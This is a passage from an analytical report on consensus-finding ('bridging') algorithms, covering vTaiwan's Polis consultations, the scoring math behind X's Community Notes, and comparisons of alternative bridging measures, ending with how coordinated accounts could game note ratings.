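The government put more effort into Join, a petition platform that also uses Polis. Participating agencies have to respond point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures, though they don't have to adopt it. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that nearly five million people were on Join, compared with 200,000 who had ever taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. Join's users were also older and less focused on technology than vTaiwan's. One petition called for caning people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted, and the statements that won broad agreement were about preventing these crimes, for example by fitting cars with alcohol locks.

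Civil servants gradually took over the volunteers' role. In a January conversation on archive.tw (2020), Tang said a network of officials modeled on vTaiwan had processed 60 cases, about two a month. Another figure, apparently vTaiwan's own total, had "not changed much." In an interview on archive.tw (2025), Tang recalled having no budget for this work at first and said the digital ministry founded in 2022 had made it part of regular public spending.

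In 2023 vTaiwan's volunteers and the British think tank Chatham House used a grant from OpenAI to consult people on how to govern AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry asked several hundred randomly invited citizens how to protect the integrity of online information. The ministry still sought broad agreement, but participants talked in small video groups instead of voting on Polis statements.

### Were there really two camps?

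Moats and Tseng offer the most detailed criticism of the Uber consultation. They obtained daily voting data in which a Polis data scientist had recalculated the opinion groups for each of 30 days. They drew maps with lines connecting each participant to the statements that person agreed with, and read the statements in the order people wrote them.

Polis sorted participants into four groups on July 15, the first official day, then three the next day and two the day after. Statements that simply praised or attacked Uber became more common shortly after the split into two. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two camps may have hardened the division, though they say the data cannot prove it. They also found many agree votes for views associated with the other group. Some members of the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and some members of the "pro-Uber" group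 wanted stricter insurance. Moats and Tseng suggest that Polis could always look for at least three groups.

The suspicion is reasonable but hard to test with these data. Small and colleagues note that the best number of groups often changes early in a conversation, when each vote moves the map more, so the fall from four to two may only mean that more votes had come in. The recalculated groups may also differ from the ones participants saw. The maps also leave out disagree votes, so two groups that share a dozen opinions could look close even if they are far apart on whether Uber should operate. Moats and Tseng acknowledge that this omission could make the camps look less divided than they were.

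Their evidence about moderators is stronger. The organizers asked a yes-or-no question, which already encouraged people to take one of two sides. A moderator wrote the first ten statements and later deleted or reworded others. Four of the deleted statements attacked the government for failing to shut Uber down. A shorter replacement, probably by the moderator, said that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not have to express their opinions. It received more disagree votes than any other statement. Someone who wanted Uber suspended but liked being consulted had no good way to vote on it.

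Small and colleagues say that moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements. Moderators had to keep the list short because Polis could not yet choose which statements to show first. This is a fair defense of moderation in general, but it doesn't justify a replacement statement that combined two opinions.

### How much of this was Polis?

The dates in Moats and Tseng's data do not fit well with the popular version of the Uber story, which gives the software a lot of credit. In MIT Technology Review's account, each camp wanted more supporters, so people began to write statements about safety and insurance that everyone could accept. But the moderator's opening statements, from June 30, already included insurance for drivers, local taxes and the right to work for several taxi companies. A statement about insurance for passengers followed on July 2, two weeks before official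 voting began. Insurance and the right to join several fleets both feature in the magazine's account of the final agreement.

The statement about improving taxis fits the popular story better. It had the highest agreement in Uber's report, but only 233 people voted on it, which suggests that someone submitted it late in the discussion. It also offers something to both sides, since it treats Uber as a reason to improve taxis.

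A simple vote count would have found most of these statements in the Uber case anyway, especially the most celebrated ones. Suppose that the smaller camp cast a third of the votes on a statement and that 92% of all voters agreed. Even if everyone who did not agree belonged to the smaller camp, 76% of that camp must have agreed. At 82% overall agreement, as few as 46% of the smaller camp could have agreed, so Polis's method of scoring each group separately would matter more.

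The other cases also suggest that agreement on Polis was neither necessary nor sufficient for a new law. The company law passed after a consultation without Polis, while the alcohol bill failed after a successful consultation that used it. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but in each one the outcome depended heavily on whether the government at the time wanted to act.

Defenders of vTaiwan can accept much of this. Small and colleagues offer the results of Polis only as a guide for later decisions, so they do not need to show that Polis alone produced the Uber rules. According to Shareable, Tang considers the process at least as valuable as the rules it produced, because public opinion used to mean the views of unions, the media and a few scholars and councilors.

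The best evidence for this defense is the growth in participation when vTaiwan moved from its old forum to Polis. Barry reports a hundredfold increase. She also writes that volunteer moderators were no longer needed at that stage, which the Uber data contradict. Still, the old forum, with only tens of participants, could not have given the ministry, Uber and the taxi companies the votes of 1,737 people to argue over in public.

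## How does Community Notes decide which notes to show?

The Community Notes formula has much more direct power than Polis had in vTaiwan, where officials decided what to do with the agreement it found. Once a note's score is high enough, the note appears under the post for everyone on X. The company can remove a note that breaks the platform's rules, but its staff have no tool for promoting or demoting individual notes.

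### From a supermajority vote to bridging

Keith Coleman, the product executive behind Birdwatch, dates the idea to late 2019. He told Asterisk that platforms then relied on their own staff or professional fact-checkers, who often took days to check a claim, could cover few posts and lacked the trust of many users. His team showed people across the political spectrum mock-ups of notes on posts about subjects such as Covid, Nancy Pelosi and Donald Trump. People liked notes that addressed a specific claim and cited sources, even when they liked the person who had posted the claim.

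Twitter let in only 500 people on the first day of the pilot in January 2021, and for a long time the pilot had no more than about 10,000 contributors. At first they wrote under their own names. Many were uncomfortable putting their names on a correction of a president's tweet, so Twitter made the notes anonymous. The notes appeared on a separate website, and the 84% rule still decided which ones passed.

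The team wanted a rule that would be harder to manipulate, even though anyone could read the code and download the ratings. They spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, the algorithm Google uses to weight search results, but a bridging algorithm did best in their tests. It uses only contributors' ratings of notes, rather than inferring people's politics from the tweets they liked, because the team wanted outsiders to be able to run it on public data. Jay Baxter, who led the machine-learning work, argues that these ratings are also more sincere than likes, because they affect which notes appear. But that influence also gives organized groups a reason to rate strategically.

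For several months, about 20% of American users saw notes chosen by the new algorithm. Twitter then extended the notes to the whole country in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December.

Birdwatch gives every rater and every note a position on a continuous line of viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues contrast this with Polis, which sorts people into groups. Birdwatch therefore avoids the unstable group counts that Gelauff found in Polis, but it reduces all disagreement to one axis instead of two.

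### The four parts of a rating

Contributors can rate a note "helpful," "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful," which now count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Almost all possible ratings are missing. After 45 weeks, the pilot had 15,368 notes and 7,544 raters, but the median note had only four ratings. Birdwatch uses matrix factorization, a method best known from film recommendations, to explain the ratings it does have. It predicts each one as a sum:

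predicted rating = overall average + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall average is the same for every rating. Rater leniency is high for people who call most notes helpful. The rater factor is the person's position on the line of viewpoints, and the note factor shows which side the note appeals to. Their product raises the predicted rating if the two factors have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ. The note intercept is the helpfulness left over after the other parts explain as much as possible, and Birdwatch uses it as the note's score.

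A film service would use the whole sum to find films that suit one viewer, but Birdwatch leaves out the personal part and gives each note a single score for everyone.

Nobody tells the software who is on the left or the right. It starts with rough values for all these numbers and adjusts them step by step to make the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

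Here "intercepts" includes the overall average and rater leniency. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The other two are penalties that keep the numbers small unless the ratings support larger ones. The line of viewpoints emerges because people who disagree about one note tend to disagree about others. According to *Community Notes by X*, a forum post that explains the algorithm, negative factors roughly correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right.

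Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had given fewer than ten, which left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. From 124,241 ratings, the software estimated 20,699 numbers: two for each note, two for each rater, and the overall average. A note is labeled "Helpful" if its intercept is at least 0.40 and "Not Helpful" if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings."

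### Why one side's support isn't enough

Without the penalties, scoring a note is like fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note factor. If the raters are neither lenient nor strict, the line's height at viewpoint zero is the overall average plus the note intercept.

In this simplified example, half of the raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and half have +0.5, and the overall average is 0.2:

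| | Rating at −0.5 | Rating at +0.5 | Note factor (slope) | Height at zero | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | No |
| Two-sided note | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | Yes |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + (−0.5 × −1) = 1 from its supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 + (0.5 × −1) = 0 from its opponents. These predictions match the actual ratings exactly, and the slope accounts for the whole difference between the two sides.

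Extra supporters on the same side do not raise a note's intercept. Suppose nine people at −0.5 rate the one-sided note 1 and one person at +0.5 rates it 0. The note now has 90% helpful ratings, enough to pass the old 84% rule. But the best line still runs from 1 on one side to 0 on the other, so the intercept is still 0.3.

A note is harder to score when only one side has rated it. If ten people at −0.5 all rate it 1, many lines fit perfectly because they only have to pass through one point, so the algorithm picks the line with the smallest total penalty. Together, the intercept and the product of the factors must add 0.8 to the overall average. Putting all of it into the intercept would give a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8², or 0.096. The smallest penalty is 0.043, with an intercept of about 0.36 and a note factor of about −0.89. That intercept is just below the threshold.

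If the two penalties were equal, the intercept with the lowest total penalty would be 0.64, and the note would appear without any ratings from the other side. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty on intercepts five times as high because they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones.

The threshold alone requires little support from the other side. If everyone at −0.5 and a fifth of the people at +0.5 rate a note 1, the line has a height of 0.6 at zero and the intercept is exactly 0.40. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the note factor must now also lie between −0.5 and +0.5. In this example, more than half of the people at +0.5 would then have to rate it 1.

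In the pilot data, the notes with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors near zero, so a plot of all the notes looked like a diamond. Baxter acknowledges that the algorithm itself imposes this shape, so the plot is not independent evidence that the best notes are the least partisan.

### Whose ratings count?

Birdwatch fitted the model twice. The first fit gave each note a provisional label, which the software used to filter raters. To be kept, a rater needed at least 66% of their early ratings to match the labels, counting only notes labeled helpful or not helpful. A rating was early if it was among a note's first five and came within 48 hours, before Twitter published any ratings that the rater could copy. Raters who had written notes also needed at least five times as many helpful notes as unhelpful ones. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the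 ratings, and the software then fitted the model again to the remaining ratings.

Community Notes asks people to rate notes honestly, but it also rewards them for predicting how others will rate. *Community Notes by X* calls this the weirdest part of the system. New contributors also have to predict the outcome of several notes before they can write their own.

The criticism is fair, although the filter does not simply favor the majority. A note needs support from raters across the range of viewpoints to be labeled helpful, so a rater who backs every note from a large faction would also do badly. Careful raters with unusual views are most at risk. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a proposal by Alimohammadi and colleagues to weight raters by how reliable they have proved rather than how often they agree with others.

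### Did bridging choose better notes?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users who were not in the pilot. They showed one random group a potentially misleading tweet and another group the same tweet with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and note and rated how helpful the note was.

The December 2021 survey had 7,387 respondents and used 38 notes, chosen with the help of eight candidate algorithms. People who saw a note selected by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%, the same as the average for all the notes in the survey. Compared with the baselines, the share of people who found the matrix factorization notes helpful was about three percentage points higher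 among Democrats and ten points higher among Republicans.

The second main survey, in April 2022, had 15,935 respondents and used 46 notes. The notes reduced agreement with the tweet by about 26%, and the share of people who strongly disagreed with its claim rose from 29% to 44%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Overall, 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, with nearly 80% of Democrats saying so compared to close to half of Republicans.

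The fall from 41% to 26% is not surprising. The researchers used the December survey to choose their algorithm, and an algorithm chosen for its results on one survey often does less well on the next. The April survey also included notes that scored too low for Twitter to show. Because the April survey did not test the 84% rule again, the evidence that bridging informs people better than a supermajority vote comes from a single survey with 38 notes, and I consider it promising but not settled.

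When the researchers asked whether the tweet was accurate, instead of whether people agreed with its claim, the notes had no significant effect. The researchers suspect that some people accept a correction but still call the tweet accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

Twitter ran a live test in which it showed notes to a random subset of users. Users who saw a note on a tweet were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. The researchers think the true effect was larger, because delays in their data put some people in the wrong group. The test compared notes with no notes, so it shows that the chosen notes changed behavior, but not whether bridging chose better notes than a vote would have.

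### The rules around the core

X has added many rules to this model since 2022, some of which make it more cautious. According to *Community Notes by X*, the software refits the model with extreme ratings from imaginary raters to estimate how much a note's score could change. It seems to use the lower end of that range when deciding whether to show the note. Contributors can also tag a note with reasons for their rating. If enough choose the same negative tag, the note needs an intercept of 0.50 instead of 0.40 to be shown.

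When people with different viewpoints agree that a note is harassment or abuse, the software also sharply lowers the helpfulness scores of everyone who rated that note helpful.

To deal with the system's size, X now fits separate models for newer regions, particular topics and particular groups of raters, and then combines their results. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) also lists a detector for cliques of people who rate together, a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip, and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings.

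X has also tried to make notes appear sooner. In 2024 the team said it used to recalculate scores every three to five hours and would soon do so within minutes. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X began testing a new way of combining scores in November 2025 after criticism that notes came too late. Trusted writers can also attach a note to a picture or video instead of one post. If the note gets helpful status, it appears on every matching copy of that picture or video.

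*Community Notes by X* describes the whole system as overwhelming and expresses a wish for a mathematically cleaner version. But anyone can check the system, because X publishes the code, the notes, the ratings and data on when contributors joined. X has also accepted code written by outsiders.

Andreou and Sirivianos used these data to rebuild the core model without the extra rules. In a random pair of one published and one rejected note, the published note has the higher rebuilt intercept 99.3% of the time. The figure falls to 88.0% when published notes are compared with all others, including those at "Needs More Ratings." The 2022 formula therefore still explains most of the difference between published and rejected notes, while the added rules probably matter more for the many notes in between.

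### Is one line of disagreement enough?

Twitter used one viewpoint factor because it had little data, and said it expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew. In the pilot, a second factor reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. By 2026 X had much more data, but every model in the system still used a single factor.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one factor was still enough. They fitted a version with two factors to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. The first factor tracked left-right politics. The second improved predictions of ratings that were not used to fit the model, while a third added little. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people can have the same politics but differ greatly in this trust. If both find a note helpful, the note has bridged a real disagreement,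 but the current system gives it no credit for doing so.

How much a note divides people on the second factor is closely related to whether X publishes it. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided people on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it.

A second factor would not necessarily get the missing notes shown. Their intercepts were just as low in the two-factor version, and some of them may be less helpful. A note that only people who trust institutions find helpful is also one-sided. X's current model doesn't show why such a note fails, but whether the note should appear depends on which disagreements X wants notes to bridge, which can't be determined from the ratings.

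### Meta, YouTube and TikTok

Meta began testing its own Community Notes in the United States in March 2025, two months after announcing that it would drop its American fact-checkers. Notes began appearing publicly on Facebook, Instagram and Threads three weeks later. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had built the system on X's open-source algorithm. The University of Notre Dame's guide *Facebook Community Notes*, which repeats Meta's description, says that Meta uses only people's history of rating notes to find agreement between those who normally disagree.

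Meta reveals much less about the results than X does. In September 2025 it said that about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, about 6% of which had been published. A year later it announced more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). It also said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026.

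These totals make it hard to tell how often contributors reach agreement. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats the 50,000 as published notes, which makes about one for every 28 contributors. But the previous year's 15,000 counted notes written, whether or not they were published. If the new figure does too, and Meta still publishes 6% of them, only about 3,000 have appeared.

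Meta also says that its notes now label twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking program did, though they may not be the same kinds of posts. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked at posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta says its program is newer and needs time. That may explain part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much unless Meta publishes its notes and ratings.

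Meta has not encouraged such scrutiny. Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* reports that when Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out of an international expansion, it also asked the Board not to focus on how the algorithm works. In its 2026 opinion, the Board said it could not answer Meta's questions conclusively without more testing and detailed data on how the algorithm performs. It recommended regular reporting by Meta and criteria for withholding notes from a country.

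In September 2026 Meta started a test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, but not in Brazil. People there can sign up as contributors, but their notes are not public yet, and Meta's fact-checking partners continue to work as before. *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's plan to start publishing notes and move away from fact-checkers once the company is confident that the system works well, but Meta has given no date.

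YouTube announced a test of viewers' notes in June 2024, and TikTok announced a similar feature, Footnotes, in April 2025. Both companies said they would use bridging to choose which notes to show. Little is public about how either system has worked in practice, and outside researchers have studied them far less than Community Notes, which they can study because X publishes the data.

### Bridging for ordinary posts

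Notes are only a small part of what people see on X. In June 2025 the company began a test that came closer to Ovadya's original proposal, because it looked for agreement on ordinary posts. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), X used early likes to pick posts that might appeal to people with different views. It then asked a small group of American contributors to rate these posts and say why they liked or disliked them, for example because a post was funny or brought people together on a divisive subject.

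X chose some participants at random and others for their range of viewpoints, which it knew from their ratings of notes. It planned to use their answers to develop an open-source algorithm that finds posts liked by people who usually disagree. Coleman told Axios that X's data already showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues," and that building on it could "change the world."

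Asking people for their reasons is a sensible addition because the answers might help X distinguish a popular joke from a post that eases a political dispute. X could also collect real ratings from people with known differences, whereas Stray and colleagues had to rely on ratings predicted by a language model.

But the test did not change what most people saw. Social Media Today quotes X as saying the ratings would not affect a post's reach, although they might one day help to "spotlight" posts with broad appeal. The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* reports that X announced another step in the test on July 24, 2025, but a wider launch does not seem to have followed. Such ratings can't have the effect on politicians and journalists that Ovadya hoped for until a platform lets them influence its main feed.

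## Do the different bridging formulas measure the same thing?

Polis and Community Notes both measure approval among people who usually disagree, but with different formulas. Remesh, a consultation platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding since 2020, uses a third. Its participants write statements and vote on one another's, as on Polis, but organizers usually choose the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians. Remesh scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least.

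### Three formulas, three winners

Suppose group A has 70 members, group B has 30, and everyone votes on three statements. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) uses the first two statements to compare Polis with Remesh. This report adds the third to include Community Notes.

| | Approve in A (of 70) | Approve in B (of 30) | Total | Lowest group rate (Remesh) | Product of rates (Polis) | Height at zero (Community Notes) |
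|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 42 | 18 | 60 | **0.60** | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Statement 2 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.43 | 0.43 | **0.71** |
| Statement 3 | 39 | 25 | 64 | 0.56 | **0.46** | 0.70 |

Each formula ranks a different statement first. The product column leaves out Polis's smoothing. The last column uses the straight-line version of Community Notes, with everyone in group A at viewpoint −0.5 and everyone in group B at +0.5, so the line's height at viewpoint zero is halfway between the two group rates. The note intercept is this height minus the overall average. That average is the same for all three statements, so subtracting it doesn't change their order.

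Under X's extra rules, Statement 3 would win instead, because the line for Statement 2 has a slope of 0.57, above the limit of 0.5 for the note factor. The result also depends on where zero is. If A were at −0.3 and B at +0.7, the line's height at zero would equal the total approval rate, so a note rated by everyone would score the same as in an ordinary vote.

In practice, the product and the lowest rate may differ less than this. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) scores statements from four Polis conversations, one on Uber in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, and reports that the lowest group rate "closely tracks" the product. But organizers mostly read the top of the list, where a small difference in score can decide which statement comes first.

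The lowest rate becomes harder to use as the number of groups grows. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe this problem in a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. If organizers also divide people by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that unites the main opponents can fail because the software predicts, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup would reject it. Konya and colleagues therefore also accepted statements with a high intercept and a note factor near zero.

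### Equal shares or equal numbers?

Statements 1 and 2 both have 60 supporters. With total approval fixed at 60%, the lowest group rate is highest when both groups approve at 60%, as with Statement 1. The product of the group rates is highest when 30 people in each group approve (3/7 of A and all of B), as with Statement 2.

Blair and colleagues trace this difference to two ideas of what it means for support to be evenly spread. The first is proportionality, where the same share of each group approves. The second is connectivity, where each pair of supporters from different groups counts as a connection and more connections are better. Statement 1 creates 42 × 18 = 756 connections and Statement 2 creates 30 × 30 = 900. Dividing by the 2,100 possible pairs gives 0.36 and 0.43, the products in the table.

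Proportionality seems the better choice for a declaration that both groups will sign, because 40 of the 70 members of A do not support Statement 2. Connectivity makes more sense for finding people on both sides who could work together.

The product also depends on where a statement's opponents are. Suppose that 30 people in each of two groups approve and 40 people in total don't. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all 40 opponents are in the larger group and the product is 0.43. If the groups have 50 members each, each has 20 opponents and the product is 0.36. In this example, Polis's formula gives a higher score when all the opposition comes from one group.

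That is reasonable if opposition from all sides is a worse sign than opposition from one. But some researchers who study veto power argue that a large, united group should be able to block a proposal it rejects. Blair and colleagues find neither argument decisive and propose that the score ignore how opponents are distributed.

### Dividing people by every statement

Their main criticism is that Polis and Remesh each divide the participants in only one way. People who agree about rent control may disagree about policing, so a score based on the division over one issue may not reflect the division over the other.

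A statement's score can depend heavily on how participants are grouped. When Blair and colleagues checked their software using Polis's own opinion groups, they reproduced Polis's scores for 371 statements almost exactly. They then regrouped the participants with their own version of Polis's clustering method. The ranking stayed similar overall, with a correlation of 0.93, but at least one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. A different number of groups might explain part of that change.

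Their alternative scores a statement by using each of the other statements to divide the participants into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't. The software calculates a score for each division and averages the results.

For example, suppose residents 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a six-person village approve of a new bus route. Residents 1 and 5 approve of a parking fee. One of these two and three of the other four support the bus route, so its lowest rate is 0.50. Residents 1, 2 and 6 approve of a night market. Two of these three and two of the other three support the bus route, so its lowest rate is 0.67. Averaging the two lowest rates gives the bus route a score of 0.58.

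Blair and colleagues prove that any score satisfying three conditions, or axioms, must be an average of this kind:

- **Additivity:** If the same people vote on two lists of statements, the score on the combined list is the average of the scores on the two lists, weighted by their lengths.
- **Anonymity:** It doesn't matter which person cast which set of votes.
- **Homogeneity:** Replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies leaves the score unchanged.

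The last two are hard to object to. Additivity is more questionable, because it gives every statement equal weight. If participants submit ten versions of the same complaint about parking, the split over parking counts ten times. An irrelevant statement also counts as much as one about the central dispute. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to remove off-topic statements, and suggest that people or language models could give platitudes less weight. That would improve the score, but someone would have to judge which disagreements matter.

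### Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean

The averaging method still needs a formula for each division, and Blair and colleagues propose two.

Pairwise disagreement follows the idea of connectivity. It takes each group's supporters as a share of the whole population, multiplies the two shares, and then multiplies by four so that the highest possible score is 1. Statement 1 scores 4 × 0.42 × 0.18 = 0.30, and Statement 2 scores 4 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.36. Statement 2 would still score 0.36 if the groups had 50 members each, so the score no longer depends on which group the opponents belong to.

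Averaged over all the divisions, this formula counts how often each pair of a statement's supporters disagrees about other statements. A statement scores well if it has many supporters who disagree about many other things.

The p-mean follows the idea of proportionality. If w is the larger group's share of the population, and a and b are the two approval rates, the formula is:

(w × aᵖ + (1 − w) × bᵖ)^(1/p)

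The number p sets how much an uneven split lowers the score. At p = 1, the formula gives the total approval rate, so Statements 1 and 2 both score 0.60. Statement 2 drops to 0.52 at p = −1 and approaches its lowest group rate, 0.43, as p falls toward minus infinity. Statement 1 always scores 0.60 because its two group rates are equal.

Blair and colleagues show that each measure follows from a short list of conditions, but the conditions do not settle which measure to use. For example, pairwise disagreement requires the score to fall to a quarter of its value when approval halves in both groups. Blair and colleagues consider it equally natural for the score to fall to half, which leads to a formula that gives more weight to variety among supporters and less to their number.

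### Tests on French voters and a Seattle wage debate

Blair and colleagues compared both measures with their version of Polis's method, setting the p-mean to the lowest group rate. They used approval votes collected during the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, which let people approve of as many candidates as they liked.

In 2007, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, both new measures ranked the centrist François Bayrou first. He had the highest approval, at 47%. The Polis method ranked him 11th. Its top candidate had lower approval and supporters who were more alike. This is the strongest evidence in the paper against relying on one division.

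The 2002 result, from 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, was less clear. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval. The p-mean and the Polis method ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, who had 30% approval but more varied supporters. The new measures can therefore produce different winners from each other as well as from Polis.

They also disagreed about a Polis conversation on Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 comments:

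| Measure | Top comment (shortened) | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Income inequality needs action, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |
| Lowest-rate p-mean | No business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Polis | Customers will pay more and may start going out less | 59% |

The p-mean's choice had more approval and more varied supporters than the Polis choice. There is no correct answer to compare these results with, but the formula would determine whether an organizer reported the common ground as support for the policy, a principle about wages, or a worry about prices.

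Blair and colleagues also tested the effect of missing votes by hiding part of the French votes and comparing each measure's ranking with its ranking from the full data. The new measures stayed stable, but the Polis method became noticeably worse when fewer than half of the votes remained. When the researchers imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show, the Polis method's ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to its ranking from the full data. A typical public Polis dataset contains about 15.5% of the possible votes.

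This test is probably too harsh on Polis, because the researchers kept its rule of leaving out people with fewer than seven votes. With 12 candidates and a random 15% of the votes remaining, only about two of the 2,836 voters would be expected to have at least seven. In a conversation with 100 statements, the average participant would have 15 votes at the same rate. The collapse may therefore come largely from applying the rule to a short list. On three smaller datasets, covering a poster competition and a choice of university tutorials, the gap between the Polis method and the new measures was smaller, although the new measures still did better overall.

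The theoretical guarantees about missing votes are of little practical help. Blair and colleagues prove that the number of participants needed for a reliable estimate grows only slowly with the number of statements. But for a conversation like Seattle's, their formula for pairwise disagreement requires more than a billion people to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. They acknowledge that such worst-case numbers may be unattainable, so the practical case for their measures depends on the experiments.

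### One line of viewpoints or several?

Community Notes places everyone on one line instead of dividing people into groups, but this also leaves out some disagreements. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second viewpoint factor, which they interpret as trust in institutions, and ran two checks on whether it was real.

First, they shuffled the ratings at random and fitted the model again. The second factor still accounted for half of the variation in the note factors, but it no longer improved predictions of unseen ratings. A large share of the variation is therefore weak evidence that a factor reflects a real divide, and whether the factor improves predictions is a better test.

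Second, they estimated raters' viewpoints without using any notes about Covid or Ukraine, then used these viewpoints to predict ratings on those two subjects. The second factor, which X leaves out, reduced the prediction error more than the first did, by 0.064 versus 0.049 for Covid and by 0.070 versus 0.031 for Ukraine. Notes about immigration and elections, by contrast, divided raters almost entirely along the first factor.

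If X added a second factor, it would have to decide whether to require agreement across both lines of division, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept agreement across either one, which would be looser.

It could also lead the algorithm to bridge differences of taste. The algorithm fits whatever pattern best predicts ratings, and Wojcik and colleagues list tone among the influences on ratings. Suppose half of the raters enjoy sarcastic notes and half dislike them, with left and right equally represented in each half. A sarcastic note gets an average rating of 1 from the first half and 0.2 from the second. If the two halves are at −0.5 and +0.5 on a "tone" factor, the note's factor would be −0.8. If X applied its limit of 0.5 to every factor, it would reject the note even though left and right agreed about it.

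Conversely, if most of the raters disliked sarcasm, the model could attribute their low ratings to the note's tone and give the note a higher intercept than it has now.

This risk is an inference from how the model works, since Andreou and Sirivianos did not test wording or tone. Their second check does not rule it out, because a taste for blunt notes would carry over from one subject to another just as trust in institutions would. They also acknowledge that part of the second factor may reflect region or language. But a third factor added little, so X would probably not have to deal with many minor differences in taste.

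### Whose disagreement counts?

All these measures give more weight to approval from people who disagree about other things, but none of them distinguishes a disagreement about civil rights from one about sarcasm.

Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements had no significant advantage on the lowest group rate in the four Polis conversations. They had expected an advantage, since opponents can read the same words differently. They used language models to simulate how different people would interpret each statement, and these simulations matched human judgments only moderately in a separate test on university speech rules. The result is still a reason not to assume that common ground is usually vague.

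Every measure also depends on whose disagreements it counts. On Remesh, organizers decide this openly when they name the groups. On Polis, the divisions depend on which statements people submit and which ones moderators accept. On Community Notes, they depend heavily on the most active raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 10% of raters had cast 61.5% of the ratings, so the line of viewpoints may describe disagreements among enthusiasts better than those among X's users as a whole.

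Another political choice is how much power a small group should have. On both Remesh and Polis, five people who form their own group can block a statement that 95 others support. Averaging over many ways of dividing the population would weaken this veto, because most other statements would split people differently. Whether that is an improvement depends on who the five are. They could be the only residents who use wheelchairs, voting on a plan to remove the ramps, or people who reject every statement.

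Choosing several statements together can protect minorities without giving them a veto. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes work that selects a representative set, which can include a minority's views without requiring every statement to please everyone. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), researchers had not yet systematically compared how fairly bridging and other selection methods represent different groups. A representative set would suit a consultation that can publish ten statements side by side, but Community Notes has to decide separately whether to show each note.

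## Can a coordinated minority fake or block agreement?

All of these formulas assume that people vote sincerely, but an organized group might vote insincerely to get a misleading note shown under an opponent's post or an accurate note removed from one of its own posts. Bridging protects better against faked agreement than against blocked agreement.

Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team told Asterisk that he liked the bridging algorithm partly for its "natural manipulation resistance."

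### Why extra votes from one side do so little

In the earlier simplified example, everyone at viewpoint −0.5 gave the one-sided note a rating of 1, and everyone at +0.5 gave it a 0. The note's intercept was 0.3, below the required 0.40, and adding a thousand more supporters at −0.5 would leave it at 0.3.

An attacker therefore needs supporters at +0.5. Suppose eight real people there have rated the note 0. If the attacker adds two accounts at +0.5 that rate the note 1, a fifth of the raters on that side support it and its intercept reaches 0.40. X also limits the note factor, and meeting that limit requires more than half of the ratings at +0.5 to be positive, so the attacker needs nine accounts instead of two.

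Nine well-placed accounts can thus succeed where a thousand badly placed ones would fail. How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to get an account into the right place.

### Accounts that only appear to disagree

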